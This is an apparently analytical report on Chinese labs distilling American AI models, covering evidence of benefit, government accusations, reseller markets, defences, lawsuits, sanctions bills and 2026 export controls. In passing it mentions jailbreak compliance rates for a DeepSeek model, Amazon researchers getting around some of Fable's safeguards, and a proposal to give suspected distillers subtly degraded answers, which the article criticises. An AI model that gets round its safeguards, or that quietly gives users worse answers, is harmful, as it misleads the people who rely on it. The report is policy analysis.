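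These tests overstate the benefits of distillation, since they have short, checkable answers and the Qwen models were already good at mathematics. Epoch AI looked for broader evidence and found it patchy. For example, Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of several reasons. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the reduction were threefold, a company with a tenth of Anthropic's computing power could do about as well as one with three-tenths without distillation.

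Distillation also seems to be losing some of its importance. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), Lambert argues that it helps most when a developer moves into a new field and needs a first set of good examples. A long period of filtering and reinforcement learning follows, and this now accounts for more of a model's final ability. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, the researcher beren (2026) likewise describes text from leading models as a fantastic start for reasoning, but not the main source of Chinese progress.

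Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers building open models have had trouble replacing an older teacher with a newer one, and sometimes a smaller model works better. If that holds for Chinese companies, keeping them away from the newest Claude might slow them less than Anthropic hopes, especially since they can learn from strong open-weight models without breaking anyone's terms.

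Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has said that the Chinese “distill our models and they can never get ahead of us.” The White House memo made the more careful claim that distilled models “do not replicate the full performance of the original.” *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic 2026) argues that this was no longer reliably true by then, and gives the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, as an example. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet once outperformed its larger Opus, and attributes much of this to Sonnet having learned from Opus. Developers can give a distilled model training that the original never had, so distillation doesn't limit it to the original's performance, although a company that only copied would always be behind.

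### Whether safeguards pass too

Anthropic warns that a model built on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. There is good reason to expect this, because such a model learns only from the text its developer collects, and a developer collecting coding examples gets very few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request. Some of Anthropic's protection also comes from separate programs that screen the conversation, and training on Claude's answers does not copy those programs.

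Distillation does transfer other traits. Some Chinese models say they are Claude, a habit Lambert thinks they picked up from Claude's text. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a student model could pick up a teacher model's preference for owls from lists of numbers the teacher had generated. But this happened only when the two models had started from the same or a very similar base model, and Claude and Qwen did not. The result suggests that safeguards won't transfer unnoticed through ordinary coding answers.

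*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* describes a small 2026 experiment in which developers trained GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek as the teacher. They reported that the student did not pick up DeepSeek's political censorship. However, their tests seem to have concentrated on finance, where censorship rarely comes up, and they had not yet tried a student with a Chinese base model.

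DeepSeek's safeguards are weak. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in September 2025 that, under a common jailbreaking technique, a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. These results don't show that distillation is the cause, because DeepSeek could have trained the model to refuse such requests, and would have had the same choice if it had used only its own data. Distillation matters to safety mainly because it helps developers who may not add safeguards build more capable models.

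### The September 2026 advisory

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as “the core—not merely a supplement” of the companies' strategy.

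Some of the dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say it distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). At least eight of the twelve models came out later, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies describe.

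The most likely explanation is that "R1" and "V3" refer to whole families of models. DeepSeek released a new version of R1 in May 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, judged it solid for its price but not at the frontier. Goldman (2025) reported in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* that DeepSeek updated V3 that August, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. Two weeks is very little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. V3.2 came out in December 2025, which leaves enough time for every model on the list, but in that case the campaign cannot have ended in mid-2025.

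The agencies may also have listed every American model that DeepSeek's accounts used, including those it only tested or wrote code with, and attached the list to its best-known products. Either way, DeepSeek may well have run the campaign they describe. But most of the list cannot help explain the version of R1 released in January 2025. The case that DeepSeek distilled American models to build that version depends on older teacher models such as GPT-4o, and on OpenAI's earlier accusation that DeepSeek had extracted its models' hidden reasoning.

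The Moonshot list raises a different doubt because it includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone use them. Moonshot could have trained on the model's answers without deceiving anyone.

The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, although distillation is probably not the main reason. The figure covers the computing for V3's final training run but not earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said when it published the number. At $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens from an American model would have added only $250,000.

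### Is distillation the core of their strategy?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. Both show that the companies want the data badly. CNAS argues that if distillation were not worthwhile for firms in such a competitive market, pursuing it would be “a remarkable strategic error.” But a company can spend heavily on something useful without depending on it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

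Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.AI were still using much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs. This counts against the claim that they mainly copy, because a company that did so would need far fewer experiments.

The timing also fits the claim poorly. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the campaigns that the agencies describe, or just as they began, and the gap widened while they were under way. However, Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and SCSP warns that convergence does not establish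 what caused it.

The best evidence on the agencies' side comes from China. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that set out a deliberate effort to distil frontier reasoning, some by researchers tied to the army and the defence industry. CNAS quotes a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies must end their “reliance on shortcuts.” It also notes that China's industry for supplying expert training data is weaker, which makes American models a natural substitute. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* replies that such an industry would grow quickly if companies needed it. On that view, losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories and milder for companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have plenty of their own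 data.

Settling the matter would require training the same large model with and without the distilled data, which would be expensive. The agencies may know more than they can publish. The public evidence suggests that distillation is a valuable shortcut in the later stages of training, and that it matters more to some companies than to others. It does not support calling distillation the core of all six companies' strategies.

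### The Chinese replies

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that China's AI progress was the result of “high-level technological self-reliance and strength.” China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

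The ministry is right that the technique is common, as Anthropic and the American agencies acknowledge. They object to the lack of permission and the use of false identities, which the ministry's argument does not address. Another charge of hypocrisy is harder to dismiss. Latent Space reported that after Anthropic's February post, many people online complained that companies which had trained their models on the internet were now protesting about copying. A writer whose books were used to train Claude without permission might reasonably see little difference between the two kinds of copying. This affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether the copying of its models weakens American export controls.

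### The market in cheap Claude access

Most Chinese people who use Claude without permission are not trying to copy it. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* (Qian, 2026) describes a large grey market whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. They buy from "transfer stations", resellers that pass requests to Anthropic from servers outside China and accept payment through Chinese apps. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions.

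Resellers' prices are typically 70% to 90% below Anthropic's. A common rate is one yuan, or about 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens. Resellers can charge so little partly because they exploit free credits, discounts and flat-rate subscriptions, and they pay for some accounts with stolen credit cards. Others cheat their customers by selling a cheap model under an expensive one's name. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 such services and found the practice widespread. One seller's "Gemini 2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real model.

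The resellers may also sell logs of their customers' conversations. Every request and answer passes through the reseller's server. A log of a programmer working with Claude contains real problems, attempted solutions and signs of which ones worked, and few datasets are better for training a coding model. Qian could not verify who buys these logs or how systematically resellers collect them, but found collections of Claude's reasoning, of unclear origin, on a public website. Anthropic's September findings, as summarized by ClawBeat, include laboratories buying transcripts from resellers, which gives the suspicion some support.

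So a laboratory could obtain millions of Claude's answers without opening an account. It would have to trust the seller's claim that they came from Claude, and the CISPA audit suggests such claims are unreliable. The customers take a bigger risk, because their employers' code and their own private questions may reach strangers, some of whom use such data for fraud.

Uren (2026) argues in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that ordinary customers keep this market in business and that the logs are a by-product. If Anthropic shut out every laboratory, resellers would still have thousands of programmers to serve. Selling Claude legally to ordinary Chinese customers would take much of that business from the resellers and make the remaining traffic easier to investigate. But it would give Chinese companies an excellent tool for writing software, and a laboratory could still pose as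 an ordinary customer.

### Defences and their cost to honest customers

American developers have tried to detect distillation, make their models' answers less useful for training, check who their customers are and warn one another. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The true reduction may be smaller, because Anthropic cannot easily measure campaigns it has not found. A cut of 90% to 99% would have left the Alibaba campaign with between 288,000 and 2.88 million exchanges. At 2,000 tokens each, the larger number is 5.8 billion tokens, which is more than the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI notes have been enough to distil R1. The difference between 90% and 99% could therefore determine whether a campaign is still worth running.

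Detection always catches some innocent people. Suppose a company has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 95% of the frauds while wrongly flagging only 0.5% of the honest accounts:

25,000 × 0.95 = 23,750 fraudulent accounts flagged

10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000 honest accounts flagged

Two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Honest customers are most likely to be flagged if their work resembles distillation, such as a researcher who tests Claude on thousands of similar questions. The company can review accounts more closely before it bans anyone, but that takes staff and time.

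Mistaking a legitimate customer for a distiller matters more if the company alters its answers instead of closing the account. NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly changing responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A customer who loses an account knows it and can appeal, but one who gets a slightly worse answer may build it into a product. If customers suspect this is happening, they will have less reason to trust any answer. Altered text could also end up in Chinese open-weight models that many Americans use. Anthropic says it wants safeguards that do not degrade the service for legitimate customers, but that will be hard to achieve whenever it misidentifies one.

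Hiding the chain of thought deprives distillers of the best training material, but it also removes a way for honest users to see where the model went wrong.

Identity checks burden people who have little to do with the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government identity document and a live selfie. It has also tightened checks on universities, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters often posed as them. Genuine applicants now face more delay, including some whom delay harms most. Qian found that businesses had sprung up to defeat each new check. Some recruit people in poor countries to pass the checks in person, and criminals could later use those people's faces and documents for other frauds.

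Sharing information between companies would probably do the most good for the least inconvenience, since a laboratory can spread its requests over several providers so that none sees the whole campaign. But Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, promises customers that it will not show their requests to the model's developer. American companies also worry about antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what they may disclose about their customers. CNAS proposes that they exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious requests. If two companies' codes matched, they would know they had received the same request without revealing its contents. The system would also need a way to correct mistakes, because one company's wrong suspicion could spread to all the others and harm an innocent customer.

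Lambert thinks it is almost impossible for a company to stop distillation while it sells access to its model through an interface. The company could keep its best model for its own products, but then thousands of businesses that build on the interface would lose it too. Uren makes a similar point about the export controls that the US government briefly placed on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation of those models, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using them.

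## Kimi K3 and the legal remedies against distillation

A developer that cannot keep every distiller out can sue those that get through or ask the government to sanction them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, is a good test of both remedies. The White House accused Moonshot of using answers from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to build K3, which anyone can now download.

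### What K3 could do

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights ten days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests but trailed Fable 5. K3 came first on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 (Coutures, Drew and Holmes, *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means*).

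Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this with DeepSeek's R1, which sold as a cheap substitute for American models. Moonshot evidently expected customers to choose K3 for its quality.

K3 was further behind in hacking. When British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The best earlier open-weight model had reached step 11. The American standards agency NIST reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

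### The accusation and the replies

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. According to DW, he said the company had built an internal system for distilling American models on a large scale and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*).

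Researchers objected that there was no public evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed. On 30 June, 16 days before Moonshot announced K3, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the export controls that had kept customers from using Fable. Moonshot could have collected answers before the controls took effect or in the two weeks after they were lifted, and used them to refine a model it had mostly finished. Training a model of K3's size from scratch takes much longer than two weeks, so Fable's answers are unlikely to explain most of K3's ability.

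Moonshot did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. It has not disclosed where K3's training data came from, according to NVIDIA, which offers the model on its website. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no factual basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

### Why nobody can recall it

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's information page, lists a format that stores most weights in about 4 bits each. The size of the download is therefore roughly:

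2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

K3's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive, so a great many people can keep a copy. Far fewer can run the model, because an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and K3 would fill about ten of them before it processed a single request.

A court could order Moonshot to stop distributing K3 and order American websites to take it down. But it could not find every copy on private servers, and Chinese websites would probably ignore the order. Companies can also retrain the model and rename it. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on an earlier Moonshot model. The article says this became public only after an independent developer recognised it. A lawsuit over K3 could therefore win money or discourage the next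 campaign, but it could not undo the release.

### Breach of contract

Anthropic's simplest claim would be that Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude to build a competing model. Anthropic would have to prove that Moonshot accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss.

American courts usually enforce terms that a customer accepts with a click, even if the customer never reads them. If Moonshot's staff opened accounts under false names, Anthropic's main difficulty would be proving who they were. If Moonshot bought logs of Claude's answers from a reseller, it may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic would then have to show that Moonshot knew about the reseller's contract and deliberately got the reseller to break it.

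Proving loss is another difficulty, since a distiller may well have paid for its tokens. Anthropic could claim the profits it lost to K3, but it would have to show which customers left because of what K3 learned from Claude and which left because of Moonshot's own work.

Moonshot could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California used this reasoning to dismiss claims against a company that had copied public posts from X and sold them. But in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that limited the use of a telephone directory, even though copyright did not protect the listings. Anthropic would have a better chance if it focused on the false identities and the evasion of its ban on Chinese customers, because those go beyond copying text.

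### Copyright in a model's answers

Copyright is a weak claim, because American law protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), when it refused to let a computer scientist register a picture with his machine as its author. If Claude writes an answer to a short question, probably nobody owns the copyright. Anthropic also gives customers whatever rights it has in the answers they receive.

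Suing in China might be worse. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized a man's copyright in an image he had made with an AI program, because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts. By that reasoning, the distillers would own the rights in Claude's answers, because they wrote the prompts.

Even if Anthropic owned the answers, Moonshot could plead fair use, which allows some copying without permission. It might lose that argument. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge rejected fair use for a start-up that had trained a competing legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries. But people had written those summaries, so the court did not have to consider the authorship issue on which Anthropic would probably lose before fair use came up.

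### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 fits distillation better. The owner must show that it took reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret and that someone obtained or used it by improper means. Under the act, improper means include misrepresentation, which would cover fake accounts, but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it.

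Moonshot would argue that asking a model questions and learning from its answers is reverse engineering, and that the answers Anthropic sells to millions of people are not secret. Anthropic's best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor's program copied millions of insurance quotes from a public website. An appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote, because no person could have collected so many by hand.

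The comparison is imperfect, because Compulife's competitor had copied part of a secret database. A distiller only trains another model to behave like Claude, without ever obtaining Claude's weights. Anthropic would have a stronger case over the chain of thought, which it hides from customers. If it could prove that Moonshot had extracted millions of hidden reasoning steps from Claude by deception, a court might well find that Moonshot had taken a secret.

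A win for Anthropic could also hurt Americans who had nothing to do with the distillation. The act applies to anyone who uses a trade secret and has reason to know that someone else obtained it improperly. After Kratsios's accusation, Anthropic could argue that every American company using K3 had reason to know this. Anthropic would still have to show that K3 contains the secret, but a small company might abandon the model rather than pay lawyers to find out.

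### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access allowed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to access information does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with authorised access who trains a model on Claude's answers has therefore probably only broken a contract.

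A laboratory that gets around a location block, or returns under a new name after Anthropic has banned it, is in a much weaker legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held Power Ventures liable because it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses.

To sue under this law, a company usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, mostly the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. The airline Ryanair won a jury verdict against Booking.com over automated access to its website, but a judge overturned it in 2025 because Ryanair had not proved the $5,000 loss. Anthropic's investigations must have cost much more than that. This may be Anthropic's strongest claim against a laboratory that used false accounts, but it would probably bring in the least money because the law would not compensate Anthropic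 for the value of what a distiller's model learned.

### Collecting from a company in China

American courts can hear a case about conduct abroad if enough of it touched the United States, as requests to American servers would. In 2024, an appeals court upheld trade-secret damages against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that Motorola had sued seven years earlier. The damages included Hytera's profits on sales outside the United States. Hytera also sold radios to Americans and risked losing that business.

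Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments, so a developer that won its case would need to find assets outside China. Anthropic's June letter to lawmakers, which Uren quotes, pointed out that Alibaba has American operations and a New York Stock Exchange listing. It is harder to collect from a smaller company that gives its models away.

A company can normally ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports made with stolen trade secrets. But an appeals court decided in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission has no power over digital files, so it could not block downloads of K3.

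*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) concludes that existing computer-fraud and trade-secret law is probably not enough against state-affiliated copying on an industrial scale. That seems right, although a lawsuit against Alibaba would be worth more than one against Moonshot.

### American developers' own training data

Anyone who sued over K3 would have to defend their own use of training data. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that it is far from settled who owns the data in AI systems. Anthropic trained Claude on books without asking their authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

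Anthropic can reply that Claude does not replace any particular book, whereas Moonshot sells a direct competitor to Claude. The *Ross* decision supports that distinction. A novelist whose readers turn to AI-generated fiction might not be persuaded, and if Anthropic defined unfair competition more broadly, more authors could use the same argument against Anthropic.

A narrower and more convincing reply is to separate how a company obtains material from what it does with it, as the judge in *Bartz* did with Anthropic's books. Under that approach, a company could learn from material it had obtained honestly, but could not use piracy or false accounts to get it. This would not excuse Anthropic's past conduct, but Anthropic has at least paid for some of it, while a distiller in China can usually avoid paying anything.

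### The White House measures of April 2026

The White House memo of 23 April, known as NSTM-4, committed the government to sharing information with American companies about distillation campaigns, helping them develop defences and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

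These measures impose a small burden. They take time from officials and company security teams, and customers may lose some privacy if companies share records of suspicious accounts. They do almost nothing to distillers unless better information leads to more bans. Uren mocked the promise to "explore" measures without taking any, and Alibaba's largest reported campaign continued for six weeks after the memo.

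The administration was careful not to condemn distillation itself. Kratsios wrote in July that legitimate distillation “plays a vital role” in open innovation, but he objected to covert copying on an industrial scale. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noticed the same distinction in the April memo.

### H.R. 8283

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*). In June, Huizenga offered it as an amendment to another bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

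The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to develop or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting around access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training other models on the closed model's answers. Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of requests, coordination between accounts, or timing that matched another model's development.

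The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the businesses that sell them fraudulent accounts. It would publish the attackers' names on a new list. The president could freeze their American assets. A committee of officials would also have to vote on whether to put the attackers, and any company they owned at least half of, on the Entity List.

That vote might never apply to Moonshot's work on K3. The original text requires it only for attacks that take place after the government's first assessment, and sanctions for earlier attacks are optional. The public list covers attacks from the previous year. If Congress had passed the original bill in December 2026, the assessment would have been due around June 2027, about a year after any distillation for K3.

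FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for the bill, argues that it would close a loophole through which Chinese companies distil American models instead of training their own. Just Security's article adds that public findings would show how much each laboratory depends on distillation, and that optional sanctions give Washington something to bargain with. If sanctions were automatic, a company would gain nothing by stopping distillation.

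Maldonado supports the bill but objects to basing federal sanctions on a private company's terms of service, which can change at any time. The bill's original definition covers foreigners anywhere, including, for example, a university researcher in Switzerland who trains a small model on Claude's answers under her own name. Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence, because a company wrongly named on the list could lose customers without learning why. American cloud providers would pay to check their customers against the list.

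### The Entity List action that did not happen

In mid-June 2026, Reuters reported that the administration was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. According to Uren, the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by October the administration had still listed no developer of open-weight models over distillation.

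A listing would probably have hurt DeepSeek less than one might expect. American companies already needed licences to send it advanced chips, and a listing would have extended that requirement to ordinary computers and software. It would not have stopped Americans from downloading DeepSeek's models, since the rules restrict what companies send to a listed organisation.

Z.AI, also called Zhipu, is already on the list. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), NIST has identified the company's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. The listing may have slowed the company down, but it did not stop Z.AI from developing or distributing a strong model.

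American suppliers would lose business from listed companies, and cloud providers would have to check whether their customers were affiliates of those companies. Beijing might do more damage by retaliating with restrictions on rare earths, which could hurt American manufacturers with no stake in AI. That risk makes the administration's hesitation understandable, but distillers can infer from the hesitation that Washington may not act while it is negotiating over trade.

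Freezing a company's assets would go further than listing it. Americans could no longer pay Moonshot for access to K3, but it is less clear whether they would have to stop using a free copy. The law behind most American sanctions does not let the president block the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Companies that use K3 could try to make the same argument for its published weights.

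### Limits on Chinese models inside the United States

The government can also reduce demand for Chinese models by refusing to buy products that use them. The 2026 defence act already restricts Chinese AI at the Defense Department and names DeepSeek, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. On 20 November 2026 two House committees proposed barring Chinese models from all federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

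The committees' investigation shows that companies using Chinese models would pay for a wider ban. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and one of them summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day. If an American replacement cost one cent more per summary, Airbnb would pay about $2,500 more a day, or about $900,000 a year. Airbnb could easily afford that, but a start-up with the same workload might not be able to.

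The food delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. It could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. Companies like DoorDash could therefore manage a ban with a year's notice, but a sudden ban could interrupt their services.

Researchers would have fewer alternatives, because they often need to examine or change a model's weights, which closed-model developers do not allow. The House Homeland Security Committee itself found that the United States had no open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Congress was working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If Congress banned Chinese models before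 good American ones were available, the companies selling closed models would gain most.

These restrictions also do little about distillation. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so a ban would take no revenue from those developers. Security is the better reason for a ban. Running a model on American servers already removes much of the risk that customers' data will go to China, but not the risk of hidden behaviour in the model.

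Two cheaper measures deal with that more directly. In June, CNAS (2026) proposed that the Commerce Department set out good practice for how cloud companies test models from developers they do not trust. The House committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, from which Cursor's customers would have learned that Composer 2 came from a Moonshot model. Both measures would take cloud companies and software makers some time and money, but nobody would have to give up a model that passed its tests.

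### Telling copying from research

Maldonado would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. Fedasiuk wants sanctions for industrial-scale fraud rather than for distillation. The table shows how six cases would be treated under the original H.R. 8283 and under a fraud-based rule.

| Conduct | H.R. 8283 as introduced | Rule requiring fraud and systematic extraction |
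|---|---|---|
| A developer compresses its own model | Allowed | Allowed |
| A company trains on answers from an open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered |
| A Swiss researcher uses her real name but breaks a ban on training | Extraction attack | Breach of contract only |
| A programmer in Shanghai uses Claude through a reseller to write an app | Not an attack, but the reseller could face sanctions | Not covered |
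| A laboratory in China uses thousands of false accounts to train a rival model | Extraction attack | Covered |
| A laboratory buys logs of Claude's answers from a reseller | Unclear, because the definition refers to "querying" | Covered only if the rule includes knowing purchases |

The narrower rule protects the Swiss researcher but needs an extra clause for the last case, because laboratories could otherwise leave the fraud to resellers. A ban on knowingly buying answers obtained by fraud would work much like the law on stolen goods. The government would have to prove what the laboratory knew, which is difficult but fairer than punishing anyone who happens to download the data.

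Usage patterns alone should not prove an offence, because safety testing can look much like distillation. The original H.R. 8283 lets developers authorise such testing, but a developer could refuse permission to its critics. Maldonado therefore wants Congress to protect academic research, security testing and open-source development by law.

A laboratory could pretend to do academic work, so the protection might apply only to people who give their real names and stay below a set number of exchanges. A limit of 200,000 a year would leave room for most research. It would also have allowed the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, so excluding such cases would depend mainly on the real-name requirement.

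## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Lawsuits and sanctions apply only after a distiller has collected a model's answers, but the licence requirement was an attempt to control access in advance. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

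### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable was for the general public and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos blocked fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix software flaws.

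Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and officials feared this could help people carry out cyberattacks. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to make either model available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national in the United States who was not a permanent resident. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

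Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of named partners to use Mythos without a licence. The exemption covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards. Officials knew who the Mythos partners were, but anyone could sign up for Fable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

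### How using a model became an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a type of private notice that BIS had often sent to chip companies. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. The earlier ones concerned particular customers and often came before a public rule on the same subject, according to Just Security. The June letter was much broader, covering every foreigner in the world.

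Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

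Neither provision mentions asking a chatbot a question. To get from them to a ban on foreign users, Commerce had to make four claims:

1. The model is "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use some item.
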